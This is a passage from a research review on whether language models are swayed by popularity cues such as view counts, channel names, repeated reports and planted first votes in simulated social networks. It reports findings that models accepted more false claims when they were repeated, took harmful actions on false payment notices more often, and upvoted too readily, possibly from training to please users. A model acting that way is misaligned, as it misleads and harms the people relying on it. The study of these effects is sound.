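Huang and colleagues also tested whether naming the channel that posted a video affects how much models trust the video. They gave all eight models each video's central claim, first without the channel's name and then with it, and this time they included the true videos. They grouped the results by the channel's verification status on Douyin, which has separate badges for individuals, businesses and organisations. The organisation badge covers government agencies, state-affiliated media and non-profits.

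These are the average belief scores:

| Type of channel | False, no name | False, with name | True, no name | True, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 72.0 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Individual | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Business | 61.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| Organisation | 47.1 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| All videos | 66.2 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

Showing the models that a claim came from a verified organisation made them more likely to judge it true, whether or not it was. Their scores fell by 10.3 points on the false videos and rose by 10.1 on the true ones, so the names did not make the models better at telling true videos from false ones. Across all 200 videos, however, the names helped, raising scores on true videos by 5.5 points and hardly changing scores on false ones.

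The fall in scores on false videos from organisations rests on very little data. The reported scores fit a group of only 6 false and 18 true videos. With six videos, changing one rating by one step moves a model's average by 5.6 points, and each model's score is a multiple of that, allowing for rounding. The average fall of 10.3 points is therefore about two steps per model in total across the six videos. More than half of it came from o3 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking, while the two Qwen models' scores did not change. The rise on true videos is more convincing because it involves three times as many videos and appeared in seven of the eight models.

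Huang and colleagues got better evidence from a second version, in which they shuffled the names. They paired each video with five names from the channels that posted the false videos and five from the channels that posted the true ones, and tested GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL. Both models gave the same video lower misinformation ratings when it carried a name from a channel that posted true videos, whether the video was true or false, so the name must explain the difference.

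Trusting a respectable name can be reasonable. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which channel names were reliable, it picked 28.8 per cent of those from the true set and 2.25 per cent of those from the false set. Names it considered reliable were therefore about 13 times as common in the true set, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one should raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.50 to about 0.93. The ratio partly reflects how the researchers chose their true videos, many of which were educational, but the names clearly carried information. A view count doesn't identify anyone, which may be why the models didn't trust it in the same way.

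Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar response to the names of news outlets. They made screenshots of neutral news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and measured how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. For a small Qwen model, the results imply that the probability of "yes" was about 0.998 with *The New York Times* at the top and 0.01 with the *National Enquirer*. A sensible judge would also rate these two outlets very differently, since the question is about the source. More worryingly, the model still tended to answer "yes" when a respected name appeared above an article with obvious warning signs.

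### Later tests of popularity and belief

All eight models in the short-video study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may react differently. Later experiments on popularity have mostly tested other things. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), simulated social media users were more likely to engage with posts that already had more engagement, but this result concerns the agents' behavior rather than their beliefs. The counts also accumulated during the simulation, so a post's appeal could explain both its early and its later engagement.

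*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) came closer to testing belief, and the models did favour popular sources. The researchers took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and other things from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and made copies with one detail changed, such as a person's nationality. They showed each model the original and the altered version as two tables and had it choose which was right. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first with no sources and then with a source attached to each table. They showed the tables in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

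In one version, the sources were newspapers with different circulations or social media accounts with different numbers of followers. All 13 models tended to side with the more popular source. They were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and were no newer than the models that judged the health videos.

This is a bandwagon effect, but the task made one easy to produce. The facts were invented, so the models had no other information to set against the popularity figures. Both answers were equally plausible and the model had to pick one, so even a very weak clue should determine the choice, as it does in Banerjee's restaurant example. GPT-4o, in contrast, had a good deal of information about the health claims and could give an undecided answer. The human experiments suggest the same explanation, since Orticio's participants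 were swayed most when they were unsure.

A follower count measures the size of an account's audience, not the response to a particular post. An account with a million followers may have more to lose by getting a fact wrong, so its follower count can be a reason to trust its posts even when nobody has liked them.

Schuster and colleagues found that models normally preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, but this could reverse when a less credible source's information appeared more than once. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examines repetition in more detail by having models judge claims alone or alongside several news reports. In some conditions, the reports were identical except for the name of the invented outlet.

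Repetition made the models more likely to accept a claim even when it contradicted facts they had learned. Gemini Flash accepted 6 per cent of these false claims when it saw the claim alone and 31 per cent when it saw three identical reports. For Gemini Pro, the figure rose from 6 to 16 per cent. Acceptance of claims that reported genuine changes to known facts also rose, from 6 to 39 per cent for Flash and from 6 to 11 per cent for Pro. The result shows that having learned the facts does not always protect a model from signs that others accept a claim. However, the test used repeated reports, which contain text that a view count lacks, rather than an engagement metric.

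The effect disappeared in Gemini Pro when the prompt included a note about where the reports came from. With the note, the model accepted none of the lies, whether it was given three copies or ten. This is consistent with Gemini Pro treating each copy as further evidence unless the prompt suggests that the copies are not independent.

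## Whether popularity made the models more confident or more suspicious

High engagement figures may have raised the scores on false videos by making the models more confident, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or by making them more suspicious. Greater confidence would move each rating further from the midpoint of 4, on whichever side it already was, while suspicion would move every rating towards "misinformation".

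Suppose a model rates one false video 3 and another 5. These ratings score 0 and 33.3, for an average of 16.7. The ratings would change to 2 and 6 if the model became more confident, or to 4 and 6 if it became more suspicious. The average would rise to 33.3 in both cases, because ratings of 2 and 4 both score 0 on a false video.

Two true videos with ratings of 3 and 5 also average 16.7, since the 3 now earns the points. Here greater confidence raises the average to 33.3 and suspicion lowers it to 0. There is also a third possibility, that the counts made the model examine each claim more carefully and so judge better:

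| | False videos: ratings | False videos: score | True videos: ratings | True videos: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 3 and 5 | 16.7 | 3 and 5 | 16.7 |
| Greater confidence | 2 and 6 | 33.3 | 2 and 6 | 33.3 |
| Suspicion | 4 and 6 | 33.3 | 4 and 6 | 0 |
| Better discernment | 4 and 6 | 33.3 | 2 and 4 | 33.3 |

Average scores on true videos would therefore reveal greater suspicion, but they might not distinguish greater confidence from better discernment. Researchers need the ratings themselves to tell those two apart.

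### What the individual ratings could show

Even without true videos, researchers could distinguish confidence from suspicion using the ratings of each false video. For a video the model was inclined to believe, such as one rated 3, the rating should fall if the model becomes more confident and rise if it becomes more suspicious. A rating of 4 leans neither way, so greater confidence should not move it, while suspicion should push it to 5. Huang and colleagues report only averages, but they have released their code and dataset, so other researchers could repeat the test and compare each video's ratings.

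A large enough rise in a model's average score would show that it had begun to doubt videos it previously believed. Greater confidence never moves a rating across the midpoint of 4, so it can't lift the score above the percentage of false videos that the model already rated above 4. Qwen-VL-Max scored 21.7 on the multimodal input without counts. If it had given only ratings of 2 and 6, about 33 of the 100 videos would have had a 6, and greater confidence could have raised the score to 33 at most.

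Greater confidence could also mean more trust in misinformation, although Huang and colleagues write that engagement increased the models' confidence "rather than inducing trust in misinformation". When a model's rating of a false video falls from 3 to 2, the model trusts misinformation more. The Qwen models accepted most of the false videos in the multimodal version, so greater confidence would have made them accept many falsehoods more firmly, and this would not have been visible in the belief score.

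### The models had no first judgment to strengthen

In the popularity test, a single prompt contained the instructions, the claim or video, and then a sentence giving the numbers of views, likes, shares and comments. The model read all of this before it answered, so it had no earlier judgment for the counts to strengthen. The only substitute for an earlier judgment is its rating from a separate run without the counts.

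Whether a model sticks to its first answer seems to depend on whether it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also mentioned another model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

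When the other model's answer was missing, Gemma had no new information. Its confidence was then almost exactly right if its own first answer was hidden, with an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was overconfident by 0.210 if it could see that answer. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

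The models in the video study saw no earlier answer of their own, so this effect can't explain their higher scores. They wrote an explanation before giving a rating, which might have committed them to a verdict. *Wired for Overconfidence*, a 2026 paper on the internal workings of stated confidence, found that a model's confidence depends on the answer it has committed to and depends little on whether that answer is correct. But the models in the video study wrote explanations with and without the counts, so commitment could explain the rise only if the counts led them to write more decisive explanations.

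Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.63. A drop 2.6 times as large would lower it to about 0.36, and the model would switch answers.

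The models' scores in the video study rose when they saw a count of 10 million views, so they probably didn't treat it as a large crowd disagreeing with them. If they had, they should have become less willing to reject false videos. Their response would be reasonable, because a view count doesn't show what viewers thought of a video.

### Whether an extra sentence could raise confidence

Popularity could strengthen both doubt and belief only if its effect didn't favour either side. Irrelevant text can have such an effect. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested how confident the model Qwen3-32B was in its own partly finished solutions to maths problems. Without irrelevant text in the prompt, the model gave its highest confidence score to 62.0 per cent of the solutions. The figure rose to 68.0 per cent with 128 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text, and to 90.4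 per cent with about 16,000. The solutions were identical in all three conditions, so they can't explain the rise in confidence.

The extra text also seemed to make the model check its work less. When Rodionov and colleagues had the model rewrite the last part of its reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases without irrelevant text and in 46 per cent with 16,000 tokens of it. The model also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often with the extra text. A fact-checking model that stopped looking for counterarguments might well give more extreme ratings.

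However, the sentence about views and likes is only a few dozen tokens long, and its length hardly changes between 100 views and 10 billion, so simply including it couldn't explain a steady rise across the nine popularity levels.

The channel-name test is a rough check on whether any extra sentence would change the scores, because it added a similar sentence to the same prompt. The average score on false videos stayed at 56.9 for the four models in the popularity test. This is evidence against such an effect, though the names carried information of their own, which could have masked a small one.

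Adding more of a video's own content did change the scores. When Huang and colleagues supplied the on-screen text as well as the frames and transcript, GPT-4o's score on false videos rose from 46.0 to 52.3 and o3's from 54.0 to 61.0. Scores on true videos fell slightly, from 72.7 to 72.0 for GPT-4o and from 16.3 to 14.7 for o3. The researchers suggest that the text made most models more sensitive to possible signs of misinformation. This pattern looks more like suspicion than confidence, but unlike a view count, on-screen text can contain real evidence that a video is false.

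### Reasons to distrust a popular video

A model told to act as a fact-checker may look for signs of deception in everything it reads. The role can't explain the rise by itself, because it was the same with and without the counts, but it could affect how a model interprets the counts. The agents in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* played social media users instead, and they were drawn to popular posts, though they may not have believed them.

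*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the task affects a model's caution. The researchers gave five models false notices, such as requests for payment, along with simulated tools for acting on them. When the researchers left out a preliminary question about the notice's credibility, the models took the harmful action 15 percentage points more often on average.

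Some evidence also supports suspicion of viral content. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that Twitter users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) reports that posts with signs of rhetorical distortion on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, received about 20 per cent more reposts and 22 per cent more likes than other posts from the same accounts. However, a distorted post isn't necessarily false, and the extra engagement may have had causes other than the distortion.

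Models could have learned from their training data that falsehoods spread widely, but this would justify only a modest increase in suspicion. If false videos were 1.7 times as likely as true ones to reach a certain view count, seeing that count should raise the probability that a video is false from 0.50 to 0.63. The probability should rise further at higher counts only if falsehoods are even more common among the most popular videos.

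Models might also recognise an appeal to popularity as a persuasive device, though one test found them poor at this. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on 50 news articles. The models had to identify nine features that can bias a reader, among them claims that "everyone knows" something and language about content going viral. Even with ten annotated examples, they were worse at detecting these bandwagon appeals than any of the other eight features. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.34 out of 1. A model that found three of the seven relevant articles and wrongly flagged eight others would get about the same score.

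This makes it less likely that the older models in the video study recognised the popularity figures as a form of manipulation. But seven articles are too few for a precise estimate, and the two human annotators often disagreed about this feature. Recognising a persuasive appeal in a long article is also harder than noticing a large number at the end of a prompt. The models in Fettach and De Bie's test often reacted to superficial cues. For example, they found authority bias in about 30 articles, compared with 19 in the human annotations, partly because they flagged ordinary references to experts. A model might similarly associate a high view count with clickbait without considering whether the count is being used to persuade anyone.

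If the scores rose only at the three highest popularity levels, the models may also have been reacting to implausible numbers, since the like counts at those levels exceeded those of any video in the collection. That explanation would be weaker for a rise between 1,000 and 10 million views.

### How models respond to repeated claims

Repetition is another sign that a claim is circulating widely, and people tend to find repeated claims more believable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether models do too. Four models played social media users and read five short feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The experiment used 100 statements.

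Google's Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements 0.98 points higher for truth than new ones, Qwen2.5-7B rated them 1.01 points higher, and Llama-3.1-8B rated them only 0.10 points higher. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change detectably. Bouleimen and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as mildly sceptical of repeated content, but they are referring to its lower ratings for interest and sentiment. The experiment therefore provides no clear example of a model rating a claim as less true because it was common.

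The study's main value for interpreting the video results is its method. Bouleimen and colleagues describe the effect of repetition with a simple equation:

repeated rating = original rating + offset + tilt × (original rating − 4)

The original rating is the statement's average rating when it was new. The offset measures how far all ratings shift together, and the tilt measures whether they spread out from the midpoint or move towards it. On the video study's scale, where 7 means misinformation, suspicion would appear as a positive offset and greater confidence as a positive tilt. In the example with ratings of 3 and 5, suspicion has an offset of 1 and no tilt, while greater confidence has a tilt of 1 and no offset.

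For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt was −0.37. A statement originally rated 2 would rise to about 3.6, while one rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1. Repetition made Gemma accept doubtful statements more readily, but it did not make its judgments more extreme. None of the four models had a detectable positive tilt for truth. Signs that a claim is common therefore do not generally make models more confident, although a view count might work differently from repetition.

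### Measuring discernment separately from trust

Kanaan and colleagues show how to measure discernment and overall trust separately. In one test, models rated the credibility of genuine public information and of narratives written by other models. Before some ratings, the researchers showed the models a warning, examples of misleading content or an unrelated message.

The unrelated message lowered Gemma-2-27B's average rating of the generated narratives by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered the average rating of the genuine information by 0.30 points, so the gap between the two narrowed from 0.61 to 0.50. In a test using only the generated narratives, Gemma might have seemed better at resisting misinformation after the message. The message had nothing to do with popularity, so even irrelevant text can make a model more suspicious.

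However, human annotators who checked 150 of the generated narratives judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, and could not show any to be false. Gemma's small gap is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects falsehoods. With archived news, the same model rated credible items 2.09 points higher than claims that fact-checkers had found false.

The gap between average ratings isn't a perfect measure of discernment either. Suppose a model gives three false videos misinformation ratings of 5, 5 and 3, and three true videos ratings of 3, 3 and 5. The averages differ by 0.67. If the model becomes more confident, the ratings change to 6, 6 and 2 for the false videos and 2, 2 and 6 for the true ones. The gap doubles to 1.33, but the model still gets the same two videos wrong.

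Kanaan and colleagues address this with a second measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In the video task, the AUC would be the probability that a randomly chosen false video gets a higher misinformation rating than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC is 0.67 both before and after the model becomes more confident, because the order of the ratings doesn't change. A uniform increase in suspicion wouldn't change the AUC either.

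The third measure is the response criterion, which shows how readily a model puts an item in one category rather than the other. For example, a model might flag 70 per cent of false videos and 30 per cent of true ones. If high view counts raised these figures to 85 and 50 per cent, the model would catch more misinformation because it needed less evidence to flag a video, but under standard signal detection theory its ability to tell true from false would be almost the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unrelated message similarly shifted the criterion by about 0.3 while changing the AUC by less than 0.005.

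If popularity makes a model more confident, its ratings should spread out, but the AUC and the share of videos it flags should stay the same. If popularity makes it more suspicious, it should flag a larger share of both true and false videos. The AUC should rise only if the model gets better at telling true videos from false ones.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment should use both true and false claims, and it could take them from Huang and colleagues, who wrote the opposite of each of their 200 claims to study the effect of wording. Using both versions would give 200 true and 200 false claims on the same subjects. Most of the true claims would be denials and most of the false ones assertions, so the researchers should also analyse the two kinds of wording separately.

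Each model would rate every claim in separate conversations under several conditions:

- with no added sentence
- with an irrelevant sentence of similar length that also contains four numbers, such as details of the video file
- with counts based on 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million views, all within the range of real videos
- with counts based on 10 billion views, to measure the effect of an implausible figure

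The test needs the irrelevant sentence as a control because extra text has raised confidence in one experiment and lowered trust in another. The researchers should also repeat the test with a prompt that asks how accurate the claim is without mentioning misinformation or fact-checking. If popularity raises suspicion only under the original prompt, the fact-checker role must be part of the cause.

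Random variation could easily hide an increase in confidence. If a model that usually rates a claim 4 happens to rate it 3 or 5, its next rating will probably be closer to 4. Ratings would then seem to move towards the midpoint even if popularity had no effect. To avoid this, the researchers could use one set of runs without counts to sort the claims by their initial ratings, and a second set to measure the change. Averaging ten runs per condition would also help detect smaller effects. For GPT-4o, it would reduce the smallest detectable change in the claim-only score on the original 100 false videos from about 3 points to about 1.

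The results could then be compared with these patterns:

| | Misinformation ratings of false claims | Misinformation ratings of true claims | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater confidence | Move away from 4 | Move away from 4 | Unchanged |
| Suspicion | Rise | Rise | Unchanged |
| Better discernment | Rise | Fall | Rises |
| Bandwagon effect | Fall | Fall | Unchanged |

A model could show a mixture of these, such as greater suspicion and slightly better discernment. The offset, tilt and AUC would show how much each contributed.

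Testing whether popularity strengthens an *initial* judgment requires a second version in which the model rates each claim before it sees any counts. As in Kumaran's experiment, the next prompt would either show or hide that rating. It would then give either the view counts or the irrelevant sentence and ask for a final rating. The irrelevant sentence is needed as a comparison because seeing its own answer could make the model more confident, and the researchers might attribute that confidence to the counts. If the counts moved ratings further from the midpoint than the irrelevant sentence did, and only when the first rating was visible, they would be reinforcing the model's commitment to that rating. If they had the same effect when the first rating was hidden, they would be making the model more certain in some other way.

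## First votes in simulated social networks

When popularity counts accumulate, one early vote could influence many later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this on people in *Social influence bias* by giving real comments one arbitrary first vote. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language-model agents. In the best-known version, the agents behaved like people after an early like but not after an early dislike.

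### One arbitrary vote on a real site

The human experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. Users of such sites vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that the researchers randomly gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone. Users who didn't know about the experiment then cast 308,515 votes on these comments. That is about three votes per comment, so one planted vote could make a large difference to the score a reader saw.

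MIT News reports that the planted upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised the average final score by 25 per cent. These are relative changes, so if 50 in every 1,000 viewers would normally upvote a comment, 66 would after the planted vote. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT, general news or "fun".

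A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also led other users to add upvotes, apparently to offset a vote they thought unfair. In a 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor explains that the two effects cancelled out in the long-run scores.

A planted vote might raise a comment's score by attracting more favourable voters, without changing anyone's mind. Muchnik and colleagues could examine this because they observed the same users repeatedly. According to Taylor, the planted votes led to more voting, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted particular kinds of people. They also found that the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users, so changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect.

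People don't always correct an unfair downvote. A researcher told Inverse that in a later experiment on Reddit, upvoting a comment had no effect on its final score, while downvoting it "dramatically" lowered the score. An agent that follows dislikes more readily than likes therefore resembles the people in the Reddit experiment more than those in the earlier one.

### The same test with simulated users

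In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a simulator of social media platforms and used it to repeat the first-vote experiment. The language model Llama-3-8B played 3,600 users, each with an invented name, profession and personality. The researchers collected 116,932 real Reddit comments on the same seven topics as in the human experiment and had a language model write posts for the comments to respond to. Each comment began with one like, one dislike or neither.

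The simulation ran for 40 steps. At each step, an account controlled by the researchers published 200 posts, each with one to ten comments. Every agent had a one in ten chance of becoming active. An active agent read one post and could like or dislike the post or its comments, or do nothing. The agents saw each comment's score but read no statement of what the majority thought. This design avoids an objection in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), that models recognise such a statement as part of a herding experiment.

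Comments that began with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people, but those that began with a dislike ended with significantly lower scores among agents than among people. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are more inclined to herd and that humans have "a stronger critical mind".

Comparing disliked comments with untouched ones within each group measures herding better than comparing agents' scores with people's. The two groups voted on different comments, more than a decade apart, and may differ in how freely they give likes, so their scores could differ even if they herd equally. For example, if untouched comments averaged 2.0 and disliked ones 1.9 among people, and 0.8 and 0.7 among agents, both groups would have responded to the dislike in the same way, despite the agents' much lower scores.

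The planted vote may also account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues define the score as upvotes minus downvotes. If this total includes the planted vote, a disliked comment starts one point behind an untouched one and stays there unless an agent offsets the dislike. If all 3,600 agents took part in one run, about 360 were active at each step, giving 14,400 readings over 40 steps. The controlled account could publish 8,000 posts in that time, so the average post would have had fewer than two readers. A low final score could then mean that the agents ignored the dislike rather than copied it.

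Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by leaving out the planted vote and reporting how often the next reader likes or dislikes the comment. Muchnik and colleagues' figure of 32 per cent for the next reader is one such measure.

### False posts with a first like or dislike

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether a first vote affects how agents respond to misinformation. They took 21,919 false statements from an existing dataset, including "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta" and "The location of Battle of France is Seattle". Each statement became a post with one like, one dislike or neither. This time the agents could write comments, and GPT-4o rated each comment from 1 (the writer fully believes the statement) to 10 (the writer completely rejects it).

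With 100 agents, the first vote made no visible difference. With 10,000 agents, posts that began with a dislike drew more disagreement in the comments than the other posts, while posts that began with a like drew about as much as those with no vote. Yang and colleagues infer that agents herd on false posts only in response to dislikes, and that this herding is stronger in larger groups.

The larger experiment had almost the same number of agents per post as the smaller one, because the researchers used 219 posts with 100 agents and all 21,919 posts with 10,000. Each active agent read five posts, and in both experiments the average post was read about seven times over the 30 steps.

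The large experiment produced far more data, with 1,393 comments per step compared with about 14 in the small one. Split equally among the three kinds of post, that is about 464 and 5 comments each. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points for an average of 464 comments and 2.2 points for an average of 5. A dislike could therefore have had the same effect in both experiments but been detectable only in the large one.

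Likes had no effect, which is modest evidence against a bandwagon effect on belief in false claims. This fits with the short-video experiment, in which popularity did not make models more accepting of such claims. But one like is a much weaker signal than millions of views, and a model needs little help from votes to judge a claim about where France is. A claim about an unfamiliar diet would be a harder test of whether likes influence models.

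Like the short-video experiment, this one included no true posts, so it can't show whether a dislike made the agents better judges or just more critical. Comments are also an imperfect measure of belief, because an agent playing an argumentative user may dispute a statement just to stay in character.

### How one vote can change what agents see

A first vote may also affect which posts agents read. Yang and colleagues ranked posts with a formula based on one that Reddit had published:

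hot score = log₁₀(the larger of |net votes| and 1) + sign × (seconds from 8 December 2005 to posting ÷ 45,000)

Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, and the sign is 1 if they are positive, 0 if they are zero and −1 if they are negative. For a post published on 1 August 2024, about 588 million seconds after the starting date, the scores are:

| Net votes | Vote term | Time term | Hot score |
|---|---|---|---|
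| +1 | 0 | 13,076 | 13,076 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −13,076 | −13,076 |

The first like adds 13,076 points, while the next nine together add one. Posts with a positive total always rank above posts with a total of zero, which always rank above posts with a negative total. Reddit users noticed the problem on the real site. In *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?*, Alfonso quotes one who thought that a post downvoted within seconds was "more than likely completely damned".

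This could not directly distort the experiment with real comments, because the planted votes were on comments and the formula ranked posts by their own votes. The simulator kept the 300 highest-ranked posts and showed each active agent one of them at random. A disliked comment was therefore as likely to appear as a liked one, except to the extent that reactions to the comment affected votes on its post.

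In the experiment with false statements, the planted votes were on the ranked posts. The version with 100 agents kept only the top 50 posts for agents to read. The researchers added 30 posts at each step, about ten liked, ten disliked and ten without votes. If the agents cast no votes of their own, the 30 liked posts and 30 posts without votes would more than fill the 50 places by the third step, leaving no room for disliked ones. By the fifth step, liked posts would fill the whole list. The larger versions had the same proportions.

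The agents did vote, and their likes would have kept some disliked posts in view. A disliked post needed two more likes than dislikes from agents to reach a positive total. The disliked posts that stayed in view would therefore have been unusual, because several agents had already read them and perhaps discussed them at greater length. Yang and colleagues found that agents moved towards rejecting false statements as discussions went on, so longer discussions could produce more disagreement under disliked posts even if the dislike itself persuaded nobody. The selection could also reduce disagreement, because the posts that agents liked may have been the more believable ones.

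*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of exposure changing how many agents adopt a behaviour without changing their judgment. In one simulation, agents heard about a new behaviour from their contacts and decided whether to adopt it. When the contacts were scattered at random, 14 agents heard about it and 7 adopted it, compared with 8 and 4 when the contacts formed tight clusters. In both networks, half of the agents who heard about the behaviour adopted it.

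Yang and colleagues could remove the confound by showing posts in random order, or by ranking them without the planted vote. They could also move the sign in the formula from the time term to the vote term. Posts published at the same time with vote totals of +1, 0 and −1 would then have the same hot score, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

### Newer models and a comment that everybody likes

Zheng and colleagues also repeated the first-vote test without a ranked feed. Twelve agents read the same comment one after another. Each saw the score left by the previous agents and could vote the comment up, vote it down or abstain. Only the starting score differed between conditions. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, each with five sets of simulated people.

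An initial upvote made no difference to later voting in 30 of the 40 comparisons with a neutral start. Later readers gave more upvotes in five comparisons and fewer in the other five. The newer models may appear immune to herding only because the comment proposed longer library hours during exams, which few people would oppose. In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe, all 12 readers upvoted it in every condition. The final scores were 12 from a neutral start, 13 after an upvote and 11 after a downvote, differing only by the initial vote.

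If agents already upvote every comment, an initial upvote can't raise the rate. A fair test of its effect needs comments that agents upvote about half the time when no score is shown, so that the rate can rise or fall. Zheng and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them upvote too readily. The same model had correctly predicted that an initial upvote would attract more upvotes from people, so a model's knowledge of human herding is a poor guide to how it will vote.

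The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the results of such simulations. Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instruction for GLM-5.3 to play a participant, keeping roughly the same meaning. Depending on the wording, the model's score for matching the direction of human results across all 30 of their social experiments ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference that Yang and colleagues found between agents and people might likewise depend on how their prompt described liking and disliking. The prompt told agents to dislike content they disagreed with or found uninteresting.

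### Counts that the agents produce themselves

*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* studies popularity without planting any votes. Its simulation has 558 agents, all running on the model Qwen-8B and based on real users of the Chinese platform Weibo and the links between them. It starts with 50 real posts about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and covers one day in three-minute steps. At each step, about five agents see a feed that shows how many likes and reposts each post has so far. They can read a post, like it, repost it or quote it with a comment.

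The researchers varied the length of the feed and what the prompt described as normal behaviour. Feeds had 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts, always including three from accounts the agent followed. One version of the prompt gave no norm. Another described a typical mix of 80 per cent likes, 15 per cent reposts and 5 per cent quotes, and a third described 90 per cent reposts and 10 per cent quotes. None specified how often agents should respond, and in every condition agents read most posts without responding.

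Agents responded far more often to posts that were already popular. The researchers measured popularity as the logarithm of a post's earlier likes and reposts. With the shortest feed and no norm, their regression implies a response rate of about 6 per cent at a popularity of 0 and 86 per cent at a popularity of 1. Adding up the coefficients for each condition shows how steeply responses rose with popularity:

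| Posts in the feed | No norm | Mostly likes | Mostly reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 33 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

Each figure is the increase in the log-odds of a response for a one-unit rise in popularity. When the prompt gave no norm or described liking as typical, the link with popularity was weaker in the two longest feeds than in the two shortest. When the prompt described reposting as typical, the link was stronger in all three longer feeds than in the shortest. Agents in that condition ignored nearly everything in a long feed except the popular posts. The researchers interpret this variation as a sign that the agents were responding to their surroundings and not just following the prompt.

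The link with popularity is still weaker causal evidence than a planted vote provides. The researchers set the feed length and the norm, but the agents' own choices determined the counts, so the counts partly reflect each post's appeal.

Suppose half the posts are interesting and half are dull. Each agent likes an interesting post with probability 0.6 and a dull one with probability 0.1, and never sees how many likes a post has. After one agent has voted, 86 per cent of the posts with a like are interesting, compared with 31 per cent of those without one. The next agent will therefore like 53 per cent of the posts that already have a like and 25 per cent of the others. A regression that leaves out how interesting each post is would wrongly show a strong bandwagon effect.

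This problem may be worse with agents than with people. All 558 agents run on the same model, so a post that appeals to one is likely to appeal to others, despite their different profiles. The regression accounts for popularity, feed length and norms, but not for the appeal of individual posts. Comparing the same post at different moments in a run would help only partly, because the discussion and the rest of the feed change as its count rises.

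Counts that grow naturally have an advantage because, as the researchers point out, a number invented by an experimenter lacks the history of choices that produces popularity on a real platform. Planting a random first vote and letting the agents cast the rest would keep that history while giving some posts a head start unrelated to their quality. Researchers can also start the same posts from zero in several parallel worlds, as experiments on music downloads have done with songs, and see whether the same posts become popular each time.

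## Recommendation counts in an artificial music market

The best-known experiment with parallel worlds is Music Lab, an online music market that sociologists opened in 2004. Showing download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. When researchers built a similar market for language-model agents in 2026, most of the models herded more than people had, and their herding was less likely to correct itself.

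### The human experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked. They picked each song from a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it for free.

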